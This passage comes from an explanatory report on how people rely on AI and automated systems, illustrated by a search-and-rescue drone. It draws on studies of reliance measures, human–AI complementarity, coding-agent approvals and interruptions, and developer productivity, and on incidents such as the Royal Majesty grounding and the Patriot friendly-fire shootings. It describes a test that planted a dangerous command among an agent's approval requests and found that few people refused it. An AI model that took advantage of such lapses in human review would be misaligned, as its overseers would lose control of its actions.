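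Telling leader A to trust the machine less would therefore do little good. If she followed it less often but got no better at judging when to follow it, she would reject more of its right answers along with the wrong ones. She needs help seeing which images the machine gets wrong.

The formal version uses expected scores, so that costly mistakes count for more. It compares four of them:

- R₀, the better of the scores that the person and the AI would get alone
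- R, the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever answer has the better expected score
- Rₘ, the best score that this decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did
- B, the real person's score.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Dividing by R − R₀ expresses each loss as a share of the most that the person and the AI could gain by combining their answers. The rough count for leaders A and B treated all mistakes as equally bad and assumed that an ideal leader would always know when the machine was wrong. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker knows only the probabilities, so the method doesn't count an error against a leader if nobody could have foreseen it. In a search, the scores can also treat accepting a wrong "clear" report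 as far worse than making an unnecessary check.

R is hard to estimate when every case is different. Researchers who treat each image as unique overestimate R, because they in effect give the rational decision-maker the answers in advance. Grouping similar images tends to make the estimate too low. Guo and colleagues mainly treated images as unique, but confirmed their conclusions by grouping them.

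Their results change the interpretation of an experiment described earlier, in which Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law school questions. People followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions reduced it much more. Guo and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, and that adjusting people's overall level of trust matters less.

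They also reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Showing people the AI's accuracy led to a similar reliance loss to showing them a heatmap of influential words, but a smaller discrimination loss. The AI was so much better than the people that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the people's opinions. A rescue service should therefore check that R is well above R₀ before it blames a coordinator for either loss.

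### Counting both errors in a quiz

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of error in a quiz tournament. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, each team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

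Teams stuck with a wrong answer in 3.9% of the cases where an AI had supplied the right one. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have been misled. Both rates are far below those of leaders A and B, partly because the players were good at using advice and partly because of how Gor and colleagues define the errors. Under their formulas, a team that swaps one wrong answer for another commits neither error. The over-reliance rate also includes cases where only one of the two AIs was wrong, so the other may have backed the team's right answer.

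Here too, the average rates did not show the worst situation. The under-reliance rate rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, and over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A coordinator could face something similar if a ground party and the drone both miss the same person. The service should therefore test her on cases where a second source wrongly confirms her view.

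The tournament also measured delegation, the decision to let a machine act before anyone has seen its output. In another part of the game, AIs could answer without asking, and a wrong answer could lose points for the whole team. Teams could mute an AI to prevent this. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but 73% of muting decisions came later than would have been best in hindsight, often after the AI had already lost points for the team. A service that records only how a coordinator handles finished reports would miss this kind of error, such as letting the drone keep choosing sectors long after it has begun to choose badly.

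### Approving and interrupting coding agents

The largest records of reliance at work come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users had to approve each action before the agent took it, but they could switch this off. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

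Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work between one instruction and the agent's next stop. Approvals alone would suggest that trust grows with experience, while interruptions alone would suggest the opposite. Anthropic suggests that people shift from approving every step in advance to watching and stepping in when needed.

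This is plausible, but agents that run without approvals also give users more occasions to interrupt. People who disliked the agent may have stopped using it, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. Interruptions also don't always indicate distrust. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical information or corrections, and in 7% they had got enough help to carry on alone.

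The records also don't show how often users approved something they should have stopped. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users could be approving so many requests out of carelessness, or they could be right to approve them if nearly all are harmless.

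Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The design is still a good model for a rescue service, because the planted command gave every tester a decision with a known right answer.

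People who check one kind of decision carefully may not check another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 programmers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Programmers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than other programmers, so knowing that someone is aware of a risk is a poor substitute for a record of what they do. Similarly, a coordinator who examines every heat image may still accept the drone's changes of route without checking them.

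### A minimum measurement plan

A small rescue service can measure most of what it needs with a short questionnaire, an exercise and the drone's own log.

| When | What to record | On which cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the coordinator first uses the drone | Her general attitude to automation, and how many "clear" reports in 100 she expects to be right | Clear air, fog and forest separately |
| During exercises | Her decision before the report, the report, her final decision, any check, the time she took and the true answer | Right and wrong flags, and right and wrong "clear" reports, both early and late in a long session |
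| After each exercise | Separate trust and distrust scores, and a new estimate of how many reports are right | The same conditions as before |
| During real searches | Reports, checks, overrides, interruptions, weather and the number of free parties | Every report, logged automatically |
| After a change to the detector | The exercise again | Including cases that only the new version gets wrong |

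Wischnewski and colleagues found that in most studies of calibration, the match between trust and capability, researchers check only whether people trust a better machine more than a worse one. People could pass that test while trusting both machines too much. The coordinator's estimate addresses this weakness because the service can compare it with the results of its trial. If she expects 95 of every 100 "clear" reports in fog to be right, and only 85 were right in the trial, she expects too much.

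Asking the coordinator for her decision before she sees the drone's report might make her more careful than usual. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and co-authors that tested a similar change. People predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and some gave their own estimate before seeing an AI's. Their accuracy did not clearly differ from that of people who saw the AI's estimate at once. That is only one study, and the question would still take time during a real search, so it belongs in exercises. The coordinator can say whether she would send a party without the drone's report, even though she often can't say whether the gully is empty before the drone has flown there.

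Like the forecasting test, the exercises need extra errors. The drone's overall error rate is 2%, so without them it would take about 1,000 reports to test the coordinator on 20 wrong ones. But if a fifth of the reports in an exercise are wrong, she may come to think the drone is much worse than it is. The service can reduce this risk by spreading the errors over several exercises and telling her the drone's real error rate after each one. It should never plant errors in a real search.

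## Testing whether the team performs better than its members

A good machine and a leader who trusts it about as much as it deserves can still make a poor team. Suppose each of the 100 heat images the two leaders judged had only two possible answers, person or no person, so that overriding a wrong answer always gave the right one. The machine alone got 80 right. Leader A accepted 72 of its right answers and overrode 8 of its wrong ones, so her team also got 80 right. Leader B accepted 78 right answers and overrode 14 wrong ones, so her team got 92 right.

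The team's score is the machine's score, plus the number of overrides that corrected a mistake, minus the number that introduced one. Leader A's overrides corrected 8 mistakes and introduced 8, so they left the score unchanged. Leader B's overrides corrected 14 and introduced 2, which raised the score by 12. A service that looked only at how often the leaders followed the machine might think both were well calibrated, because each followed it about as often as it was right.

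Even leader B's score doesn't prove that she and the machine should work together. If she would have scored 95 without it, the machine is causing her to get three more images wrong. The service also needs to know how well she does alone.

### Complementarity

A team shows complementarity if it performs better than either member would alone. For this to happen, the members must make mistakes on different cases, and the leader must be able to tell which cases those are.

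The table uses illustrative figures to show how much each condition matters when the machine scores 80. "Unrelated" means that the machine being wrong on an image doesn't make the leader more likely to be wrong on it.

| Leader's score alone | Both right | Only the machine right | Only the leader right | Best possible team score | Disagreements she must settle correctly to beat the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
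| 80, same mistakes as the machine | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | Impossible |
| 80, unrelated mistakes | 64 | 16 | 16 | 96 | More than 50% |
| 60, unrelated mistakes | 48 | 32 | 12 | 92 | More than 73% |

If the person and the machine always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so it makes no difference which one the leader believes. The National Academies committee cites a similar argument that calibrating trust doesn't matter when the performance of person and machine is highly correlated.

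If a leader who scores 80 alone makes mistakes unrelated to the machine's, she could raise the team's score to 96. But if she settled their 32 disagreements by tossing a coin, the team could expect to score only 80. The leader who scores 60 has a harder job, because the machine is right in 73% of their disagreements and she has to pick out the minority in which she is right.

### What 106 experiments found

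*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Across the 370 resulting comparisons, the teams on average did worse than the better of their two members by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations.

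Vaccaro and colleagues say a team shows "augmentation" when it does better than the person alone, and "synergy", another word for complementarity, when it does better than either member alone. A drone's maker could truthfully advertise that the drone improves coordinators' judgements of heat images, even if a service would get better results by accepting all the drone's answers.

The average conceals large differences between kinds of task and team.

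| Comparisons | Team against its better member, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | +0.19 |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation tasks. Their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

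Experiments by Cabrera and co-authors show how much the person's own ability matters. They used an AI that was 73% accurate at both identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They judged only 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Another reason, shown by the arithmetic above, is that a weaker leader has to settle more of the disagreements correctly to match the machine.

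Confidence scores and explanations made no significant difference on average, much as in the experiments on displays described earlier.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, and their results were positive on average but could have been due to chance. The mountain search as a whole is closer to these three, since the drone flies over the ground and the parties walk it. The analysis also left out tasks that one member can't do alone. Its average is therefore a poor guide to how a whole search will perform, though it is a reason for caution when a coordinator decides whether to accept or override a report.

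The AI systems in these experiments were also much weaker than those of 2026. If the same pattern holds, better AI will outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person to those tasks will make the result worse. But newer models do far more open-ended work, such as writing software, where the few early results were more favourable to teams.

The experiments may also have put their human participants at a disadvantage. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 studies. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. When people had both feedback and explanations, teams tended to outperform their better member by 0.3 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range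 included no gain. When people had explanations but no feedback, teams performed worse than their better member by 0.31 standard deviations.

None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so the difference may be due to something else about the studies that gave it. The difference is still a good reason to let coordinators practise on images with known answers before anyone tests the team.

### When both members are calibrated

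Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, study mathematically what happens when one person and one AI model, both already calibrated, choose from a fixed set of answers. They define calibration over groups of cases. Suppose the drone's software can tell only fog from clear air. It is calibrated if the chance it gives of being right matches the true average in each of those two groups. A coordinator who can also tell gullies from slopes can be calibrated over smaller groups, and so knows more.

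Even when the human and the machine are both well calibrated, the team can lose information that one of them had. Whether this happens depends on whether the team combines their two answers or delegates each case to one of them.

One way to combine answers is to multiply odds. Suppose the software gives a 90% chance that an image shows a person, or odds of 9 to 1. The coordinator answers "person" for 80% of images that contain one and 20% of those that don't. If she answers "person" for this image, her answer multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 20 = 4, giving 36 to 1, or a chance of about 97%.

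This is correct if she and the software use separate evidence, such as the walker's plans and the heat image. But if both looked at the same image and the software had extracted everything useful from it, the right figure is still 90%, and the team has counted the same evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on 28,997 classifications of photographs by 145 people. The best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combined result. In a second test, on skin lesions, a simulated human saw only details the model didn't have, such as the patient's age and sex, and the best-calibrated model produced the best team.

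Both combining methods they analysed can preserve the model's calibration but generally lose the human's. The coordinator answers "person" whether she is 55% or 99% sure, so the combined result can't reflect how sure she is.

Delegation avoids this loss because the chosen member's answer stands unchanged, but a program has to choose that member. To choose best, it must identify every case in which the person would do better. The more expert she is, the more knowledge the program needs, and it may end up with enough to replace her. If the walker's sister has just phoned the coordinator with new information, the program can't use it when choosing. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore think combining is the more natural choice when the person knows a lot that the software can't observe.

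A 2025 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg shows that, apart from trivial rules, no fixed rule for merging calibrated probabilities can guarantee that the team will always do at least as well as its weaker member. A service therefore can't work out how good a team is from its members' separate test results, even if both did well.

The paper assumes that the person and the model are both well calibrated, though real people and models often aren't. This assumption strengthens its negative results, since the problems arise even in favourable conditions. But a team can lose some of the person's calibration and still be more accurate than either member, and the theorems don't show how often that happens. They also don't cover members who learn about each other over time, or teams with several people, such as a coordinator and her ground parties.

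### Developers who thought they were faster

The members of a team can also be wrong about whether they work better together. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this with programmers in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which covered 246 tasks and 16 experienced developers, on projects where they had worked for five years on average.

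Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that the developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long they had taken.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Because the trial didn't measure AI working alone, it tested only for augmentation, the easier standard, and these teams didn't meet it.

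The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten who had also been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 newcomers, but either result could be due to chance.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. It concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

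People still report much larger gains than other measures show. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made the work three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made the work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

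In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. By the company's own index, its models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence. The answers came from informal polls that people completed with little effort, and a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

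The figure of 12 could be roughly right for some people's work without contradicting the figure of 1.9, because faster work on one step often has to wait for another. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an MIT and Wharton School study of more than 100,000 developers. Agents that wrote code alongside a developer increased the lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. The researchers blamed the gap on "human bottlenecks" at later stages. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges each day that its researchers are more than twice as productive, but some colleagues disagree.

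Likewise, a drone could photograph three times as many sectors, but if its reports wait in a queue for the coordinator, the team may not find the walker any sooner. The service should therefore measure how many people the team finds and how long it takes, and treat the coordinators' impressions as a separate result.

### Decisions with no answer key

A team can be scored out of 100 only if someone knows the right answers. Benk and Sokol think calibration suits only well-defined choices, which they call "small-world" problems, where people can list the options and outcomes and could in principle learn the probabilities. In a "large-world" problem, people may not know all the options or even what they want. Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory, thought it ridiculous to apply the theory to large-world problems.

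Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust assumes that someone can judge whether the advice was correct, that the standard for judging it stays the same, and that the options are already settled. An AI can change the standard by changing what its user wants. The options may not be settled either. In their hiking example, a measure of whether the hiker trusted the AI's choice of path wouldn't show whether she had considered turning back. They add that researchers often turn large-world problems into artificial small-world ones so they can score the answers.

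Benk and Sokol describe a reply from the decision theorists Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue in a 2025 paper that many experiments leave the decision problem underspecified. Without a defined problem, researchers can describe what participants did but can't show that it was wrong. As Berger and colleagues summarise the argument, even an ideally rational participant couldn't have found the right answer in some of these experiments. On this view, researchers should specify the problem better before they criticise participants' judgement.

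Benk and Sokol respond that methods such as Guo and colleagues' measure of reliance work only after someone has decided on the goals and options, which is usually the hard part.

The decision theorists are right that a service can't fairly accuse a coordinator of relying too much on the drone unless it can say what she should have done with the information she had. But their method requires payoffs that it can't determine. Someone had to choose the figure of 500 minutes for a missed person, and a different figure would change which decisions count as mistakes.

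For a "clear" report, the service can set the payoffs and score the coordinator's decisions. If she must choose whether to keep searching in a storm, experienced coordinators can instead review how she decided, including whether she considered waiting for daylight and weighed the danger to the parties. Benk and Sokol concede that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ended in an injury, so the reviewers shouldn't learn how the exercise ended until they have given a verdict.

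### An acceptance test for the team

Before a rescue service relies on a coordinator and drone together, it can test them in staged searches for hidden volunteers. The organisers write all the scenarios before assigning them at random to three arrangements: ground parties without the drone, the drone with every report accepted without review, and the full team. Coordinators are not allowed to drop a scenario because they would prefer to have the drone for it, a problem that weakened METR's second trial. No coordinator should see the same scenario twice.

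| Part of the test | What the organisers do | Pass mark, fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic workload | Run a full night shift, with radio traffic, tired parties and calls from the family | The team loses less, in missed people and wasted time, than the same parties without the drone |
| Seeded errors | Insert wrong "clear" reports and false flags, both early and late in the shift | The team loses less than it would by accepting every report |
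| Lost communications | Cut the link to the drone in mid-sector, and later the radio to one party | Every unfinished sector goes back on the list, and a party searches it |
| Decisions with no answer key | Bring in a storm when the search is half finished | Reviewers who don't know the outcome approve how the coordinator decided |

The workload has to cover the coordinator's whole job. The National Academies committee cites an argument by Chiou and Lee that people may be right to rely on a machine that does a task worse than they would, if this frees them for something more important. A coordinator who leaves the heat images to the drone may use the time to help a party get down safely from a cliff, but a test with images alone would show only that the images were read less well. The committee also describes "strain tests", in which one member has to give something up to help another. The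 organisers could have a party get lost in cloud while the drone is halfway through a promising sector, and see whether the coordinator diverts the drone to help them.

The organisers seed extra errors, so the service has to adjust the results to the real error rate. If the machine were wrong on only 2 images in 100, and leader B still accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 2.5% of right ones, she would on average correct 1.4 mistakes and introduce 2.45. Her team would score about 97 and the machine alone 98, even though the same skill added 12 points in the test.

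This reversal depends on treating all mistakes as equally bad. If she handled "clear" reports in the same way, each override would mean sending a party to check. With the earlier figures for checks and missed people, her overrides on 100 reports would lose about 19 minutes and save about 560. The service should therefore set both the pass mark and the weight given to each kind of mistake before it sees any results.

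The test also needs enough cases to rule out luck. For a comparison with the machine alone, only the overrides matter. If leader B's overrides were as likely to do harm as good, she would get at least 14 of 16 right only about one time in 500, so her gain over the machine is convincing. A rule that limits the chance of passing by luck to 5% would require at least 12 good overrides out of 16. The service can't know in advance how many overrides a coordinator will make, but it can set the 5% rule in advance and apply it to whatever number she makes.

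Drills for lost communications give much weaker evidence because a service can run only a few of them. Twenty drills without a lapse would show, with 95% confidence, only that lapses happen less than about 14% of the time. Engineers can test the drone's part of the response many more times in simulation and use the live drills to check whether the coordinator notices the alert and has a party to send.

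If the team loses less than the ground parties would alone, but more than it would by accepting every drone report, it has achieved augmentation without complementarity. The service may still want a person to decide, for legal or ethical reasons, but it should know how much more the team loses as a result. It could also stop asking the coordinator to judge the reports on which her overrides do more harm than good. If it does this or retrains her, it should test the team again on new scenarios with the same pass mark.

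## Misuse: when people rely on the machine too much

A rescue service could approve a coordinator and her drone in spring and have a worse team by autumn, even though the drone hasn't changed, because she now checks fewer of its reports and misses more errors when she does check.

Accepting a report without checking it can be reasonable. Given the earlier trial figures, the coordinator is right to accept the drone's reports in clear weather, although a few will be wrong. A missed error doesn't prove that she relied on the drone too much. She misuses the drone if she accepts its reports from fog just as readily.

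### How over-reliance builds up

Over-reliance usually begins when the machine performs well. In clear weather, about 179 of every 180 checks would find that the drone was right, so a coordinator who keeps sending parties up the hill only to confirm its reports comes to see checking as a waste of time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

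She then turns to other work, such as the radio, the tired parties and the walker's family. The service may have bought the drone to free her for this work. But once it fills her time, she has to drop some of it to go back to checking.

When she does look at the evidence, the drone's answer affects how she reads it. If the map already marks the gully as clear, she opens the heat image expecting an empty gully, and a faint warm patch looks to her like a rock. Without the label, she might have wondered what the patch was.

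Finally, her skill decays because she rarely reads a heat image without help. Suppose her checks once caught 80% of errors and now catch 60%. If a check still takes 5 minutes and a missed person counts as 500 minutes, the threshold for checking rises from 1.25% to about 1.7%. Under the rule, she should now check fewer reports, which gives her even less practice. The rule gives the best choice for tonight's search but doesn't account for the value of staying good at checking.

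Researchers use two terms for failures caused by over-reliance. Complacency means failing to check the evidence, as when the coordinator never opens the heat image. Automation bias, in its narrower sense, means seeing the evidence but still deferring to the machine, as when she opens the image, sees the warm patch and accepts "clear" anyway. Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" more broadly, for over-reliance in general. They divide its errors into omissions, where people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and commissions, where people act on its wrong advice.

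Separating complacency from automation bias helps a team choose a remedy. A coordinator who never opens the image may need more time or fewer reports. If she opens it but still defers to the machine, more time may not help, and she needs better evidence or more practice at reading images.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot steered by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind and current. Over about 34 hours, the ship drifted 17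 miles off its track and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the positions from the same GPS receiver that was feeding wrong ones to the autopilot, so the plots always agreed with the map on the screen. The ship also had a working Loran-C receiver, a separate system that used radio signals from land. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice that afternoon, but the NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking them.

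The alarm they depended on had the same weakness. It sounded when the GPS position differed from the autopilot's dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. With the antenna disconnected, both calculations used the same heading and speed, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

Evidence from outside the ship did not change anyone's mind either. The chief officer saw an object on radar about where he expected the first buoy of the shipping lane, and assumed it was that buoy without confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, well to the west. The next officer on watch never saw the second buoy but told the ship's master he had seen it, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead, the officer acknowledged their reports but did nothing.

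Both kinds of failure occurred on this voyage. The crew showed complacency in not noticing the letters "SOL" and "DR" on the receiver's small display, which meant that it had lost its satellite position. The second officer showed automation bias by believing the map despite evidence that the ship was off course.

To rely on the navigation system, the crew needed a way to know when it had left its operating conditions, and they didn't have one. The system needed a satellite signal, and the only warnings that the signal had gone were a one-second chirp and small letters on a display, in a chart room behind the main console. The installer had never connected the receiver to a loud external alarm. The crew had also left the depth alarm on its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

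The letters were visible throughout the voyage. An inspector on an earlier trip could have found a more general sign of overreliance, because the officers regularly plotted their positions from the receiver they were supposed to be checking. The NTSB thinks that three and a half years of reliable GPS may have convinced them that a second source was unnecessary. But comparing the two receivers took very little time, so even a tiny chance of error would have justified the check.

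*On Your Watch*, a text on automation on ships' bridges, objects to the NTSB's description of the grounding as a "single-point catastrophic failure". It argues that no single failure could have caused it, and that the important question is how the gap between the ship's real and supposed positions grew unnoticed. The NTSB's own findings support much of this argument, since the NTSB also blamed training, equipment design and the second officer's inaction. A better-protected cable would have prevented this grounding, but the officers would still have been checking the GPS against itself.

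### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer classifies objects on radar. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Early in the same war, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot, as CNAS (2017), an American policy institute, recounts. The system had classified the F-18 as a ballistic missile.

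The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew looked for other evidence by sending the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. But the computer's criteria for a hostile missile already included the lack of a reply, so the silence gave them no independent evidence. The Tornado's reply equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have tried a second, simpler query, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them.

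The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had done little to teach them to spot false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew followed their rules of engagement, so it would be unfair to blame the shooting on one team's carelessness. Much of the over-reliance was built into the rules, the training and the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have.

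The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, explains why so much trust in Patriot was misplaced. The system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war it engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. It mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile and fired on it only twice, or about once in every 20,000 flights. But because real missiles were so rare, those two shootings made up 18% of its 11 engagements, the same share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives for friendly fire. A crew member who knew only the one-in-20,000 figure would have badly underestimated the chance that a target identified as a missile was a friendly aircraft.

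The army was using the system in conditions where it had no evidence that the system was competent. The identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises, which was a clear warning. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

Another sign was that some of the skills the crews' officers needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied", according to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years.

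The army had reasons to train crews to fire quickly. The Register (2004) quotes a US government report on a Patriot battery at Dhahran that failed to intercept a Scud missile because of a software fault. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. In 2003, the Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, better identification equipment and better links to other radars. Without the information from that equipment and those radars, operators with more control would still have had little to base a decision on.

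### A robot that had already failed

Under pressure, people can follow a machine even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room. Smoke then filled the corridor, an alarm sounded, and the robot directed them away from the route they had taken in. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier.

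Computerworld New Zealand (2016) reports that participants in other experiments, which did not involve an emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Pressure may explain the difference, since people in a smoky corridor have little time to think and may assume that an emergency robot has information they lack. They may also have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger, which would make following it less reckless than it looks. The result is still a reason for a rescue service to include time pressure in its exercises, because a coordinator who doubts the drone in a classroom may trust it when a walker is missing and it is getting dark.

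### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The study didn't assign people's level of knowledge, so other differences between the groups, such as occupation, may explain part of the pattern. But the result suggests that a short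 introduction to AI might make beginners more likely to over-rely on it.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped but say they can't prove it. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had taken it some years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

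### Doctors given faulty advice

A more recent experiment shows that people can still rely too much on AI after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

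Doctors offered unchanged advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in both groups consulted it.

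The trial didn't include a group without AI, so its result doesn't establish how much believing wrong advice lowered doctors' scores. Doctors who received unchanged advice may have scored higher than they would have alone. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore be help that the other group didn't get, and only the rest would be harm from believing wrong advice.

The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result doesn't depend much on how good GPT-4o was. Newer models may make fewer such errors, but doctors would then get less practice at catching them.

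### Endoscopists after AI arrived

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when experienced doctors go back to working without AI. A colonoscopy examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same 19 doctors still did some examinations without it.

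In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

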